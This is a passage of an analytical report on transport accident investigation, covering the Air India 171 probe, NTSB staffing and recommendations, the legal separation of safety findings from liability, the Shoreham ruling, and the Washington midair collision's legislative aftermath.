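On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people on the aircraft and on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the investigation, and disputes began almost immediately over who else could take part.

ICAO offered one of its investigators, who was already in India, as an observer. India first declined, according to Aviación al Día's *India rejects presence of ICAO investigator in probe* (2025), which called the offer uncommon because in earlier cases the countries concerned had asked for ICAO's help. India then changed its mind and granted the investigator observer status, Singh's *Air India crash probe* reported the same month.

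The pilots were less successful. By July, reports were suggesting that pilot error had caused the crash, and the Airline Pilots' Association of India (ALPA India) asked to join the investigation. It argued that Annex 13 allows qualified technical advisers and that pilots' unions routinely take part in the United States, Britain and Australia (The Week, *ALPA India asks AAIB to include its representatives as observers*, 2025).

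The legal argument was weaker than the practical one. By ALPA India's own description of the rules, accredited representatives nominate these advisers, and those representatives come from other states. When India runs the investigation, an Indian union therefore has no obvious representative to nominate it and needs an invitation from the Indian bureau.

The bureau did not invite the union to take part. The bureau's head met the union in October 2025, and the union's president afterwards told the news agency PTI that the bureau had cited government norms for not including the union's pilots as experts (The Week, 2025). An official told ETV Bharat that there was "currently no scope" for outside organisations in a government-led investigation, and confirmed that American and British investigators and Boeing were already involved.

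Boeing's presence is normal under the international rules, and the investigation probably needs it. But the pilots' union has no one in the investigation, even though public suspicion fell mainly on the pilots. If opposing interests keep parties honest, admitting only one side is worse than admitting both or neither. This does not mean that the Indian investigators will reach the wrong answer. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) assured parliament that the investigation was "fair, impartial and judicious", which the pilots would have found easier to believe if their union had taken part.

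Nearly ten families in Britain asked the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for help. In a letter of 9 April 2026, the branch replied that it had only expert status in the Indian inquiry and no authority to carry out a technical review, according to Punjab Kesari's *‘Only expert status, no right to conduct technical review’* (2026). The branch's *Anniversary Statement* (2026) describes its job as passing on information that the Indian bureau has approved for release.

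On the first anniversary of the crash, India issued a progress statement instead of a final report. Britain was still looking forward to the report "in due course", according to the UK Department for Transport's *Air India Flight AI-171 anniversary statement* (2026).

### What it would cost to rely on someone else

Government laboratories are the most natural substitute for a manufacturer's engineers, because they have test equipment and no product to defend. But the agency that runs a laboratory may itself have an interest in the outcome. A defence laboratory, for example, would be an awkward choice for the 2025 collision near Washington, which involved an Army helicopter. Laboratory staff would also have to learn the design of the failed part before they could test it properly, and would usually need the manufacturer's drawings to do so. The main drawback is the added time, though the laboratory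 may also charge for taking its staff off their own projects.

Universities offer a wider range of specialists, but few academics can leave for a crash site the same day, and some will have consulted for the companies concerned. Government agencies also have trouble hiring them quickly. Elias explains that the NTSB could skip the normal procurement procedures for contracts above $25,000 to speed up an investigation. Doing so weakens the checks on who gets the money, and Elias notes that critics had faulted the agency's financial management in the past.

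A larger permanent staff would do more for independence than either, because NTSB employees could both collect the evidence and judge what the parties said about it. In 2006 the administration proposed raising the agency's budget from $80 million to $100 million in a single year, mostly to hire about 75 investigators and support staff. If the whole increase had gone to those posts, each would have cost roughly $270,000 a year at 2006 prices. That is a lot for one employee but little compared with the $600 million at stake in a single crash.

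Even so, an investigation body could not plausibly hire enough staff to replace the parties entirely. Most specialists in a single company's equipment would have nothing to do in a normal year. Many would come from the manufacturers, and their knowledge would go out of date once they left those companies. Extra staff would be more useful for questioning the parties and attending more small crashes than for replacing outside help.

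An independent panel like the one in the USAir investigation is probably the best value for the hardest cases, because the NTSB would pay for a panel only when it needed one.

Congress has been reluctant to fund a larger NTSB staff. When the agency asked for 100 more employees in 1999, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, who had once been nominated to the Board herself, praised its work but called the request a "big leap" in funding and told the agency to set priorities. Senator John McCain complained that only 15% of Board members' travel over five years had been related to accidents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002). Spending on other travel, such as trips to Paris, makes it harder to argue for more investigators. With its staff still close to the 1998 level, the NTSB uses outside parties partly because they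 know the equipment and partly because it doesn't have to pay them.

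## Separating safety findings from blame and liability

Investigation bodies leave questions of guilt and compensation to others to encourage parties and witnesses, who may face lawsuits or even prosecution, to keep talking.

### What "no blame" means

A no-blame investigation may find that a person or firm acted wrongly, but it does not decide whether anyone committed an offence or owes damages. After the imagined derailment, investigators could report that the driver braked too late, that the railway twice postponed the automatic braking, and that the regulator should have refused the second delay, even though all three would probably feel blamed.

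Investigators and courts apply different tests. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The braking delay would meet that test even if the railway had good reasons for it and broke no rule. A court deciding on damages would normally also ask whether the railway had been careless.

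ICAO adds that investigators sometimes have to rely on hypotheses, which it thinks courts should not treat as evidence. The NTSB's conclusion about the jammed valve in the USAir 427 crash is a good example.

### How American law keeps the two apart

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. The rule can hurt either side. A family suing Boeing over the USAir crash could not show a jury the NTSB's finding about the valve, and Boeing could not have used a finding that a pilot had pressed the wrong pedal if the NTSB had made one.

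The bar on using NTSB reports in lawsuits covers only the "Board accident report", which the eCFR's *Title 49* defines as the one containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. The leaders of the working groups write separate factual reports. NTSB investigators who testify in a lawsuit may consult and quote their own factual reports, but not the Board's report. A jury could therefore hear that a train's brake pressure was low, but not that the NTSB thought this caused the derailment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists preserving the Board's impartiality and stopping lawyers from extracting its employees' opinions among the reasons for limiting staff testimony.

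The statute mentions only civil actions for damages, so it does not by itself keep a report out of a criminal trial. In criminal cases, the NTSB prefers its staff to testify by deposition (sworn questioning outside the courtroom) and only after the factual report is released. It acknowledges in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) that this may be impossible at a coroner's inquest or before a grand jury.

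Cockpit recordings have the strictest protection. When the FAA first required voice recorders in 1964, people commenting on the proposal insisted that only accident investigators should use them. According to ICAO, the FAA agreed and promised not to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but said it could not bind the courts.

Congress later set limits for the courts and the NTSB. The NTSB may not publish a cockpit recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports go into the docket. The U.S. Code (2019) has a similar rule for recordings of train crews, which would apply to the derailment.

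Someone who wants the recording for a lawsuit has to persuade a judge. The judge listens to it in private and may release it only if the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

### The Annex 13 disclosure test

For air accidents, *Annex 13* (2024) protects a longer list of records. It includes cockpit recordings, statements to investigators, messages between the people operating the aircraft, medical information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' own analysis, and draft reports. A state may release these for another purpose only if an authority it has designated, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation or future ones. ICAO divides the decision into six steps:

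1. Identify the public interest behind the request, such as a criminal trial or open government. Curiosity is generally not enough.
2. Check that the protection applies. It covers cockpit recordings no matter who has them, but covers the other records only while the investigators hold or control them.
3. Send the person to the original source if possible. A doctor, for example, should still have a pilot's medical records.
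4. If the request is for legal proceedings, confirm that they involve an important disputed fact that nobody can establish without the record.
5. Weigh the competing interests. Relevant factors include consent, safeguards against wider release, and signs of gross negligence or criminal intent.
6. Record the reasons, so that later decisions can follow them.

The fifth step is awkward for a witness who has done something seriously wrong. She may have the most to tell as well as the most to fear, but signs of gross negligence presumably favour releasing her statement. She also has to decide how much to say before anyone has considered whether to release it. The Dutch Safety Board's promise not to give statements to the police is easier to rely on.

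ICAO hopes that published decisions will make the test more predictable. That seems the right remedy, but it will work only after many cases, and courts have not always cooperated.

The test does not cover the final report, which is public. *Annex 13* recommends only that states consider limiting the report's use, for example by letting courts see the facts but not the analysis. ICAO cites *Rogers v Hoyle*, a 2013 English case, as one where legislation could have limited the court's use of a report.

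### Does fear of punishment silence witnesses?

The argument for protecting evidence has three premises: people who fear punishment tell investigators less; investigators need what those people know to find causes; and the guilty do not escape, because police, regulators and courts can gather evidence for themselves.

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence that ICAO and the courts have relied on is thin. ICAO appeals to the "law of effect", a principle in psychology that people become less likely to repeat a response that had unpleasant consequences. It also quotes research on people's reluctance to implicate themselves or their colleagues. This evidence supports the general idea that people avoid punishment, but it does not measure how much one pilot will withhold after a court releases another pilot's interview.

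Judges have disagreed about how much proof they need that disclosure would have a chilling effect. The High Court of Justice's *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the English ruling on the Shoreham air crash, recounts a 2010 Canadian case between Air France and the air traffic control company NAV Canada. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an order releasing a cockpit recording, and noted that the original judge had seen no evidence that disclosure would have this effect. The English judges called the same effect "serious and obvious" when they considered a pilot's interviews, but gave no figures.

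Researchers could test the claim by comparing how many incidents pilots report before and after a well-publicised disclosure, or in countries with different rules. Even a clear result would be imperfect evidence about interviews after a fatal crash, because the witness has much more to lose than someone reporting a minor mistake.

Fear very likely has some effect. But a judge applying a balancing test needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction, and has little evidence except predictions from pilots and investigators.

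The second premise matters more in some accidents than in others. No one survived the USAir 427 crash, and the NTSB reached its conclusion from recordings, tests and simulations. After the derailment, investigators could not tell from the wreckage why the railway had postponed the braking equipment. Emails might show the reason, but someone would probably have to explain what the managers were worried about when they wrote them.

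A legal power to demand answers does not solve this problem. ICAO points out that a witness who has to speak still controls how much they say and how useful it is. For example, a manager can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a relevant meeting that investigators didn't ask about.

The third premise works well for testimony, because the police can interview the driver themselves. It is weaker for physical evidence, since nobody can repeat a test that destroys a valve, and the NTSB usually has priority over other federal agencies. For aviation, *Annex 13* suggests having a court official carry the flight recorder's data to the laboratory, or stand beside the investigators when they have to alter the wreckage, so that the court keeps legal custody without delaying the safety work.

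### The Shoreham ruling

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter, a jet about 60 years old, crashed onto a main road during a stunt at an air show at Shoreham, on England's south coast. Eleven people died, and the pilot survived with injuries. The aircraft had no flight recorder, and investigators could not recover its path from the GPS, but the cockpit had two cameras.

Sussex Police opened a criminal investigation into the Shoreham crash and took about 330 statements, while Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) ran a separate safety investigation. In March 2016 the police asked the High Court for some of the AAIB's evidence, apparently the first such request in England and Wales. The AAIB's *Shoreham High Court Judgment* explains that the transport secretary, whose department includes the AAIB, left the decision to the court. The pilots' union, BALPA, opposed the request.

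The judges refused to release what the pilot had told the AAIB, and thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release such statements. Besides the chilling effect, they argued that disclosure would be unfair because the AAIB can compel people to answer and had no clear practice of cautioning them first, whereas the police must warn suspects how their answers may be used. The police could interview the pilot under their own rules, and the court understood that they already had.

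The fairness argument is stronger than the candour argument because it does not depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. Even if disclosure never deterred another witness from speaking, it would still let the police use answers they could not have compelled themselves.

The High Court of Justice treated the cockpit film differently and released it to the police. BALPA argued that pilots would stop carrying cameras if the police could get the footage. The court was not persuaded, because these cameras were there for leisure and commercial reasons, apparently to provide film for a broadcast, and pilots would still have those reasons after the ruling. It released the film on condition that the police share it only with their experts, prosecutors and any defendants, and return it after any criminal proceedings.

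The court also stressed that no law had required the cameras, unlike an airliner's voice recorder. That distinction could easily support withholding the film, since a pilot can leave a camera at home but cannot remove a compulsory recorder. The owner's reason for making the film justified its release. If a pilot had installed the camera only to help accident investigators, BALPA's warning would have been much harder to dismiss.

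The police also wanted technical work, but during the hearing they dropped their requests for speed calculations and a laboratory report. The judges agreed that the police could investigate those matters themselves. The court refused to release reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition. It gave its reasons in a confidential annex because details in open court might have prejudiced a future trial. ICAO wanted reasons recorded so that other courts could learn from them. Confidentiality was probably necessary here, but it means other courts cannot learn from this part of the decision.

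### When a prosecutor asks

In Scotland, the Lord Advocate is both the chief prosecutor and responsible for investigating sudden deaths, so prosecutors lead the legal inquiry after a fatal crash. In a 2015 case brought by the Lord Advocate, a Scottish court applied the same British regulations and ordered the release of cockpit voice and flight data recordings. According to the High Court of Justice, the Scottish judge said the decision would set no precedent and he did not expect courts to routinely make investigators hand over voice recordings.

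Prosecutors who investigate deaths have a strong claim to the best available evidence, and if the crew died, a recording may be the only evidence. But a judge's assurance that a decision sets no precedent can give pilots only limited comfort, because they will know that one prosecutor obtained a recording and that the next can still ask for one.

The outcome can also depend on how a country has written Annex 13 into its own law. The High Court of Justice describes a 1997 New Zealand case in which investigators had refused to give the police the cockpit voice recording from a crash that killed four passengers and a flight attendant but not the pilots. New Zealand had not made Annex 13 part of its law. Its own law protected the recording only while the investigation was open and did not require a court to consider future investigations. A surviving pilot would have had little reason to feel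 protected if the police could get the recording once the investigation closed.

South Korean police searched the investigation board before it had finished investigating the Jeju Air crash. The English procedure is better because someone has to argue for protecting future investigations before the police see the evidence. But it takes time, and Sussex Police waited six months for a decision.

*Annex 13* recommends that investigators and judicial authorities agree in advance on access to the site, the preservation of evidence and how to resolve disputes. Such an agreement could settle who takes custody of the wreckage, but it cannot remove the conflict over witness statements.

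### Who pays for the secrecy

A rule meant to protect frightened pilots may also help large companies. If the NTSB finds that a manufacturer's part failed, families suing the manufacturer cannot use that finding. They have to pay their own experts to prove the failure again, and the expense of experts is a much greater burden for them than for the company.

Defenders can reply that the law protects particular records, not the underlying facts. A maintenance log does not become confidential just because the railway gave investigators a copy. *Annex 13* recommends that investigators keep only copies where possible, so that the originals stay with their owners. The privilege waiver that parties sign for the NTSB also helps. This reply holds as long as the original survives and the families know to ask for it, but the Boeing fuel tank study shows that families may not know.

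The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits still seems worthwhile. If a finding could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would fight the NTSB over every sentence. They already lobby hard over the wording, even though no jury in a damages case will see the reports. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the Board's conclusions out of court but publish as much of the test data as possible, so that families' experts do not have to start from nothing.

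Families may also want facts for reasons unrelated to money. In England, a coroner holds a public inquest into certain deaths, and the inquest may be a family's main chance to have witnesses questioned. *The Secretary of State, Regina (on The Application of) v HM Senior* (2016), decided on the same day as the Shoreham case, concerned a helicopter accident that killed four people. The Norfolk coroner had ordered the release of the cockpit recording or a full transcript, and imposed a fine when she received neither. The transport secretary successfully challenged both decisions.

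The usual argument for withholding recordings from families is that the investigators' report will contain whatever matters. *Annex 13* requires investigators to include protected material that is pertinent to their analysis and leave out the rest, so families have to trust their judgment about what is pertinent. That may be acceptable when the investigation body has a good reputation, but the families of the Muan victims would have had little reason to accept it. A judge could listen to the recording privately and tell families whether the report had left out anything important. This would protect the crew's privacy without making families rely on the investigators alone.

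Lawyers can influence testimony even in a no-blame investigation, because lawsuits can follow. The NTSB keeps lawyers out of its working groups but allows them in witness interviews. A company lawyer can also help employees prepare beforehand, and an employee who knows their employer may be listening has reason to be careful about what they say.

The NTSB limits what a witness's representative may say, which helps during the interview, and investigators can compare the witness's answers with recordings and documents. Neither measure protects employees from their own company, which can dismiss them without going to court. An investigation body could protect them better by offering each witness a representative whom the employer neither chose nor paid, and by asking for a law against punishing people for what they tell investigators.

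## How findings turn into recommendations and action

An investigation body has to state why an accident happened before it recommends anything, and its wording influences who feels pressure to change. After the imagined derailment, starting the statement with the postponed braking equipment instead of the driver's late braking would shift attention from the driver to the railway's managers and the regulator.

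### One cause or several

The NTSB often names one failure as the probable cause of an accident and lists others as contributing factors. In two railway cases in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it named a worker's action as the probable cause. In one, at Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in 2023, the operator of a track drilling machine reversed along the line and killed a colleague. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to check that the way was clear. It listed two contributing factors: the railway's supervisor did not know what the crew was doing that day, and a second supervisor required by the rules was absent. The federal railway regulator had also failed to evaluate each year which railways had poor safety records, but the NTSB included this only in a separate list of safety issues.

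Evidence cannot really justify this ranking. The worker might have lived if the operator had looked, or if a second supervisor had been coordinating the work, so calling one failure the cause and the other a contributing factor is a choice of emphasis. John Nance, a former airline pilot, said in WTOP's *How long will it take to make DC skies safer?* (2026) that no accident has a single cause and that some have 20 or 30. Companies can also dispute the ranking, as Airbus and American Airlines did after the flight 587 crash.

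But a short statement is useful because few people will read a list of 30 causes, and such a list lets each organisation blame the others. The failure closest to the accident is also usually the easiest to prove. At Great Barrington, investigators could establish that the operator did not look, but they could only estimate whether better oversight from Washington would have changed anything.

The NTSB sometimes avoids the problem by stating what both the worker and the employer contributed to an accident in the same sentence. In 2023, a trainee conductor in Baltimore fell from a railcar and was killed by his own train. The NTSB gave the cause as his unstable riding position and added that CSX, the railway, had sent him out without testing whether he could ride safely.

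The Board's probable cause for the January 2025 collision near Washington began with the regulator, citing the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path", according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The Board also cited the controllers' workload and the lack of any warning to Army pilots about errors in their altimeters, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*.

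Some people close to the case put more emphasis on the control tower's role. Susan Shoemaker, who had been responsible for quality control there, told WTOP that bad things happen when controllers don't follow the rules. FAA head Bryan Bedford testified that a controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet but didn't tell the jet's crew about the helicopter. Nance answered that nobody can achieve the perfection the rules require.

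The Board seems right to have listed the route before the controller, because the route would still have been dangerous with a better controller on duty. Listing the controller first would have made it easier for the FAA to retrain the controllers at one tower and leave the route unchanged.

### From draft to reply

The NTSB's recommendations staff work with its investigators to make each proposal "actionable, effective, and measurable". They address it to whoever can best carry it out, such as a regulator, manufacturer, union or trade association.

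Some recommendations are very specific. In September 2022 a missing lock ring let part of a seaplane's pitch control unscrew in flight, causing a crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, that killed all ten people aboard. After the NTSB's recommendation, the manufacturer changed its manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism. The NTSB closed the case in April 2026, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

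The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB sends. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Each year the Secretary must also tell Congress which recommendations about airlines the department has refused or not yet finished. For urgent recommendations, a department order (DOT, 2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days. In its guidance, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks all other recipients to meet the same deadlines and to send an update at least once a year.

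NTSB staff assess each reply and draft a response, and the Board's members approve the status it assigns. The main statuses in the NTSB's *Status Explanation* are these:

| Status | Meaning | Does it count as adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to comply | Not yet |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB asks it to think again | No |
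| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked | Yes |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the objective in another way | Yes |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further | No |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuades the NTSB that the proposal was mistaken or unnecessary | No, but it is not a failure either |

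A willing regulator can act quickly. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not easily release, and the FAA did so three days later (Roggow, 2025, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*). By contrast, the NTSB reiterated a recommendation on safety management at charter and commuter operators seven times before closing it as adopted in 2024.

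When a recipient refuses a recommendation, the NTSB can only repeat it and try to get others to apply pressure. From 1990 to 2023 it published a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements, which Deborah Hersman, its chairman in 2011, called the agency's most powerful tool for highlighting priorities. It has since replaced the list with a monthly web page about recommendations that recipients have already carried out. This seems like a step backwards, because praising organisations that acted puts little pressure on those that refused.

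The NTSB can also appeal to Congress, which can order the FAA to make changes that the NTSB can only recommend. The NTSB testifies and helps committees draft bills, as it did after the collision near Washington.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the helicopter's route passed only 75 feet below the jet's approach path. The FAA could not show that it had carried out the annual reviews in which it should have found this problem.

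In March 2025, before finishing its final report, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopters on that route and aircraft using one of the airport's runways, in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic*. The NTSB reported that the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. But in May, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*, two passenger jets had to abandon their landings because a Black Hawk came too close, and the FAA then suspended the Army's training flights in the area.

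That summer the NTSB questioned witnesses at a public hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days. It eventually published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. Investigators found that the helicopter's pilots had mistaken another aircraft for the jet, and that the whole system relied too heavily on "visual separation", in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. Staff proposed 48 recommendations, according to the television station KTVZ. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* records that the Board adopted 50, along with 74 findings, on 27 January 2026. The FAA received 33 of the recommendations and the Army eight.

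The most contested recommendation was to require ADS-B In, which the NTSB had sought since February 2008. ADS-B In receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can show pilots the aircraft around them and sound an alert. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to send these broadcasts, through a system called ADS-B Out, but not to receive them. The NTSB asked for ADS-B In again in 2021, for charter and commuter aircraft, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. The FAA preferred voluntary adoption because a rule could "take several years". When the NTSB objected, the FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing requirements were adequate.

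The NTSB then simulated how ADS-B In would have worked on the night of the Washington collision, and found that the jet's crew would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before impact and a second at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026). The pilots' union, ALPA, compared this with the 19 seconds it said the crew actually had. A simulation can't prove what the pilots would have done with the extra time, but it makes the FAA's claim that its rules were adequate hard to defend. The helicopter was not using ADS-B Out because of the Army's security concerns, so Congress also had to decide what to require of military aircraft.

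### Two bills and a public letter

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that already has to carry ADS-B Out. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, wanted to spare private aircraft owners the cost, according to AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*. In February 2026 he and three other committee leaders introduced a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 recommendations. The bill left the FAA and industry to work out which collision-avoidance technology to require, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026).

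The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that the crash "wouldn't have occurred" if the ROTOR Act had been law. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support because of the bill's requirements for military aircraft, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

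The NTSB (2026) wrote in a public letter to the sponsors of the ALERT Act on 26 February that it "cannot support the ALERT Act in its current form". All four members then on the Board, two from each party, signed the letter, along with three senior staff. The NTSB also published a comparison of the bill with the Board's recommendations. In the accompanying press release, the head of its aviation office accused unnamed people of trying to "water-down" the recommendations and of dishonouring the dead.

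An investigator who campaigns like this may find it harder to admit later that a recommendation was wrong. Language about dishonouring the dead also makes it hard for people to object in good faith that the cost is too high. But the bill's sponsors had publicly claimed that it met the NTSB's recommendations, and the NTSB was the obvious body to correct them. The letter was much more restrained than the press release.

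It seems to have worked. The sponsors met the NTSB over several weeks and revised the bill. In March, the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the actions in the new text would address its recommendations "when completed". The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to none, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*, and the full House passed it in April by 396 to 10. ALPA, the pilots' union, still withheld its support because the bill did not require airliners to carry a full ADS-B In system, a compromise the NTSB had accepted.

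The FAA published its replies in May. It told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. On ADS-B In, it promised to start writing a rule but noted that Congress might dictate the timetable. The Army agreed, at least in principle, with all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In.

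On 17 November 2026, leaders of the two chambers' transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft but had not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. As of early December, neither bill had become law. The Army had planned to resume training flights near DCA that month, but after lawmakers and the NTSB raised concerns, it had just postponed them and was aiming for January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

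The NTSB had the most influence over changes the FAA could make cheaply and by itself. The FAA restricted helicopters, stopped relying on visual separation between them and airliners near busy airports, and cut the airport's hourly arrivals from 36 to 26, later raising them to 30. The NTSB also shaped the debate in Congress, where supporters of both bills cited its recommendations in support of their own.

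It could not secure changes that were expensive or that the Pentagon opposed. It had been asking for ADS-B In for 17 years before the crash. The main change in 2025 was that 67 people died, and their families lobbied House leaders and stood beside senators at the Capitol. An investigation body can have a solution ready when political pressure builds, but it often cannot create that pressure. Despite this attention, a National Academies review commissioned by Congress found in November 2026 that some of the weaknesses persisted, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

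### What an adoption rate measures

According to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*, the NTSB was still quoting an adoption rate of more than 80% on its 50th anniversary, close to the rate Elias gave for the years up to 2006. The agency's annual report for 2025 implies an even better rate. It closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, which is about 90% adopted. (A page on the NTSB's website gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%.)

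These rates exclude open recommendations, so a regulator can delay indefinitely without lowering them. At the end of 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable. The FAA accounted for 60 of these. That year the NTSB closed only 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable.

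It is more informative to follow one group of recommendations over time. Roggow did this for all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019, about 70% of them to the FAA. By the end of January 2025 they stood as follows:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed as reconsidered or no longer applicable | 9 | 5% |
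| Open, acceptable response | 55 | 29% |
| Open, unacceptable response | 14 | 7% |

Recipients had therefore completed fewer than half of the recommendations after at least five years. If they complete all those they have promised to, the completion rate will reach 72%. That is respectable for a body that cannot compel anyone, but below the figure the NTSB usually quotes.

All these rates count easy and difficult recommendations equally. One recommendation listed as adopted in the NTSB's annual report led a passenger boat association to tell its members about a fire and its lessons. That would count as much as an ADS-B In requirement for thousands of aircraft. The NTSB also decides whether a response is acceptable, and could raise its rate by asking for less.

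Roggow's results suggest that an investigation body would raise its adoption rate by avoiding organisational causes. Recommendations about management, staffing or regulation made up 57% of the total and seemed to be more common among those with an unacceptable status, though Roggow did not test the difference for statistical significance. If the pattern is real, investigators who blame individual workers will tend to have a higher adoption rate than those who ask why managers and regulators let the danger continue. A high rate is therefore a poor goal, and some refusals, like the FAA's over child seats, are reasonable.

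### Do investigators make transport safer?

*A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation* (Vascik, Oye and McCray, 2014), a draft paper from MIT, tracked fatal airline accidents per million departures worldwide since 1950. The rate fell throughout the period. It has dropped a great deal since Congress created the NTSB, but it fell faster before then.

This does not show that the NTSB failed, because the easiest improvements usually come first and progress would probably have slowed anyway. But nobody can credit the NTSB with the whole decline after 1967, since technology, regulation and training were changing too. The data were also worldwide, so they are a weak test of an American agency.

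Vascik and colleagues treated the NTSB as an example of "planned adaptation", in which a government expects its rules to become outdated and sets up a body to keep producing the knowledge needed to revise them. They then looked for improvements that airlines and the FAA would probably not have made on their own.

Vascik and colleagues give the example of the turbine disk, a jet engine part that spins at extreme speed and can break apart. Fatal failures had led to quick action without much prompting. After a series of failures that killed nobody, however, the NTSB recommended new inspections and the FAA required them. Vascik and colleagues argue that no airline would have wanted to pay for the inspections unless its competitors also had to, and that the FAA was under little public pressure to act. They conclude that the NTSB makes the most difference when a change is expensive, the public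 is not paying attention, or someone can easily shift the blame.

This is a plausible account of how an investigator could improve safety, but they chose the examples knowing the outcomes. The long dispute over ADS-B In fits their description of a costly change with little public attention, and the NTSB failed for 17 years to bring that change about. A fairer test would take every recommendation of that kind and count how many succeeded.

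In 2012 the NTSB investigated nearly 1,500 accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, and only 27 involving air carriers. Yet the accident rate in general aviation remained about 40 times higher than for airlines. Vascik and colleagues suggest this is because a few large airlines can change their training and equipment quickly, while tens of thousands of private owners cannot, and because small crashes attract little attention. If they are right, an investigator needs recipients who are organised enough to act on its recommendations. But much of the airlines' safety probably also comes from things the NTSB does not provide, such as professional crews and standardised aircraft.

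Other researchers have mostly studied the recommendations rather than their effects. Roggow's review describes a comparison by Waycaster and colleagues of safety improvements across modes of transport from 2002 to 2009. Commercial aviation was already among the safest modes, but it received far more new safety rules than the others, partly because investigators had examined its major crashes. Investigations may therefore direct money towards preventing the accidents that frighten people most, even if spending it on road safety would save more lives.

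None of these studies compares similar countries with and without an independent investigator, or measures how accidents changed after each recommendation. The best evidence is individual cases in which a specific danger led to a specific change, such as the ban on unsafe harnesses. There are enough of these cases to make it likely that investigation bodies improve safety, but not to estimate by how much.

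An ADS-B In requirement would make a better study possible, because operators would probably install the equipment at different times before the 2031 deadline. Researchers could compare how often aircraft with and without it came dangerously close to others at the same airports. They would have to account for the possibility that the most careful operators might install it first.

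## Applying the model to chemical plants, hospitals and computer networks

Transport suits accident investigators unusually well. For example, a handful of companies build most airliners, and the FAA can order a change to all of them at once. People in other fields have nevertheless asked for their own NTSB. *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises* (Bennear, 2014) lists Fielding, Lo and Yang's proposal and one for health care from a group that includes the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger and the actor Dennis Quaid.

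The United States has since set up similar bodies for chemical plants and computer networks, and England has set one up for hospitals. None of them copied the NTSB completely, so their histories give some indication of which parts of the design matter.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990, after growing frustration with how existing agencies investigated major chemical disasters. It modelled the new board on the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). But the CSB had no funding for most of the decade and began work only in 1998.

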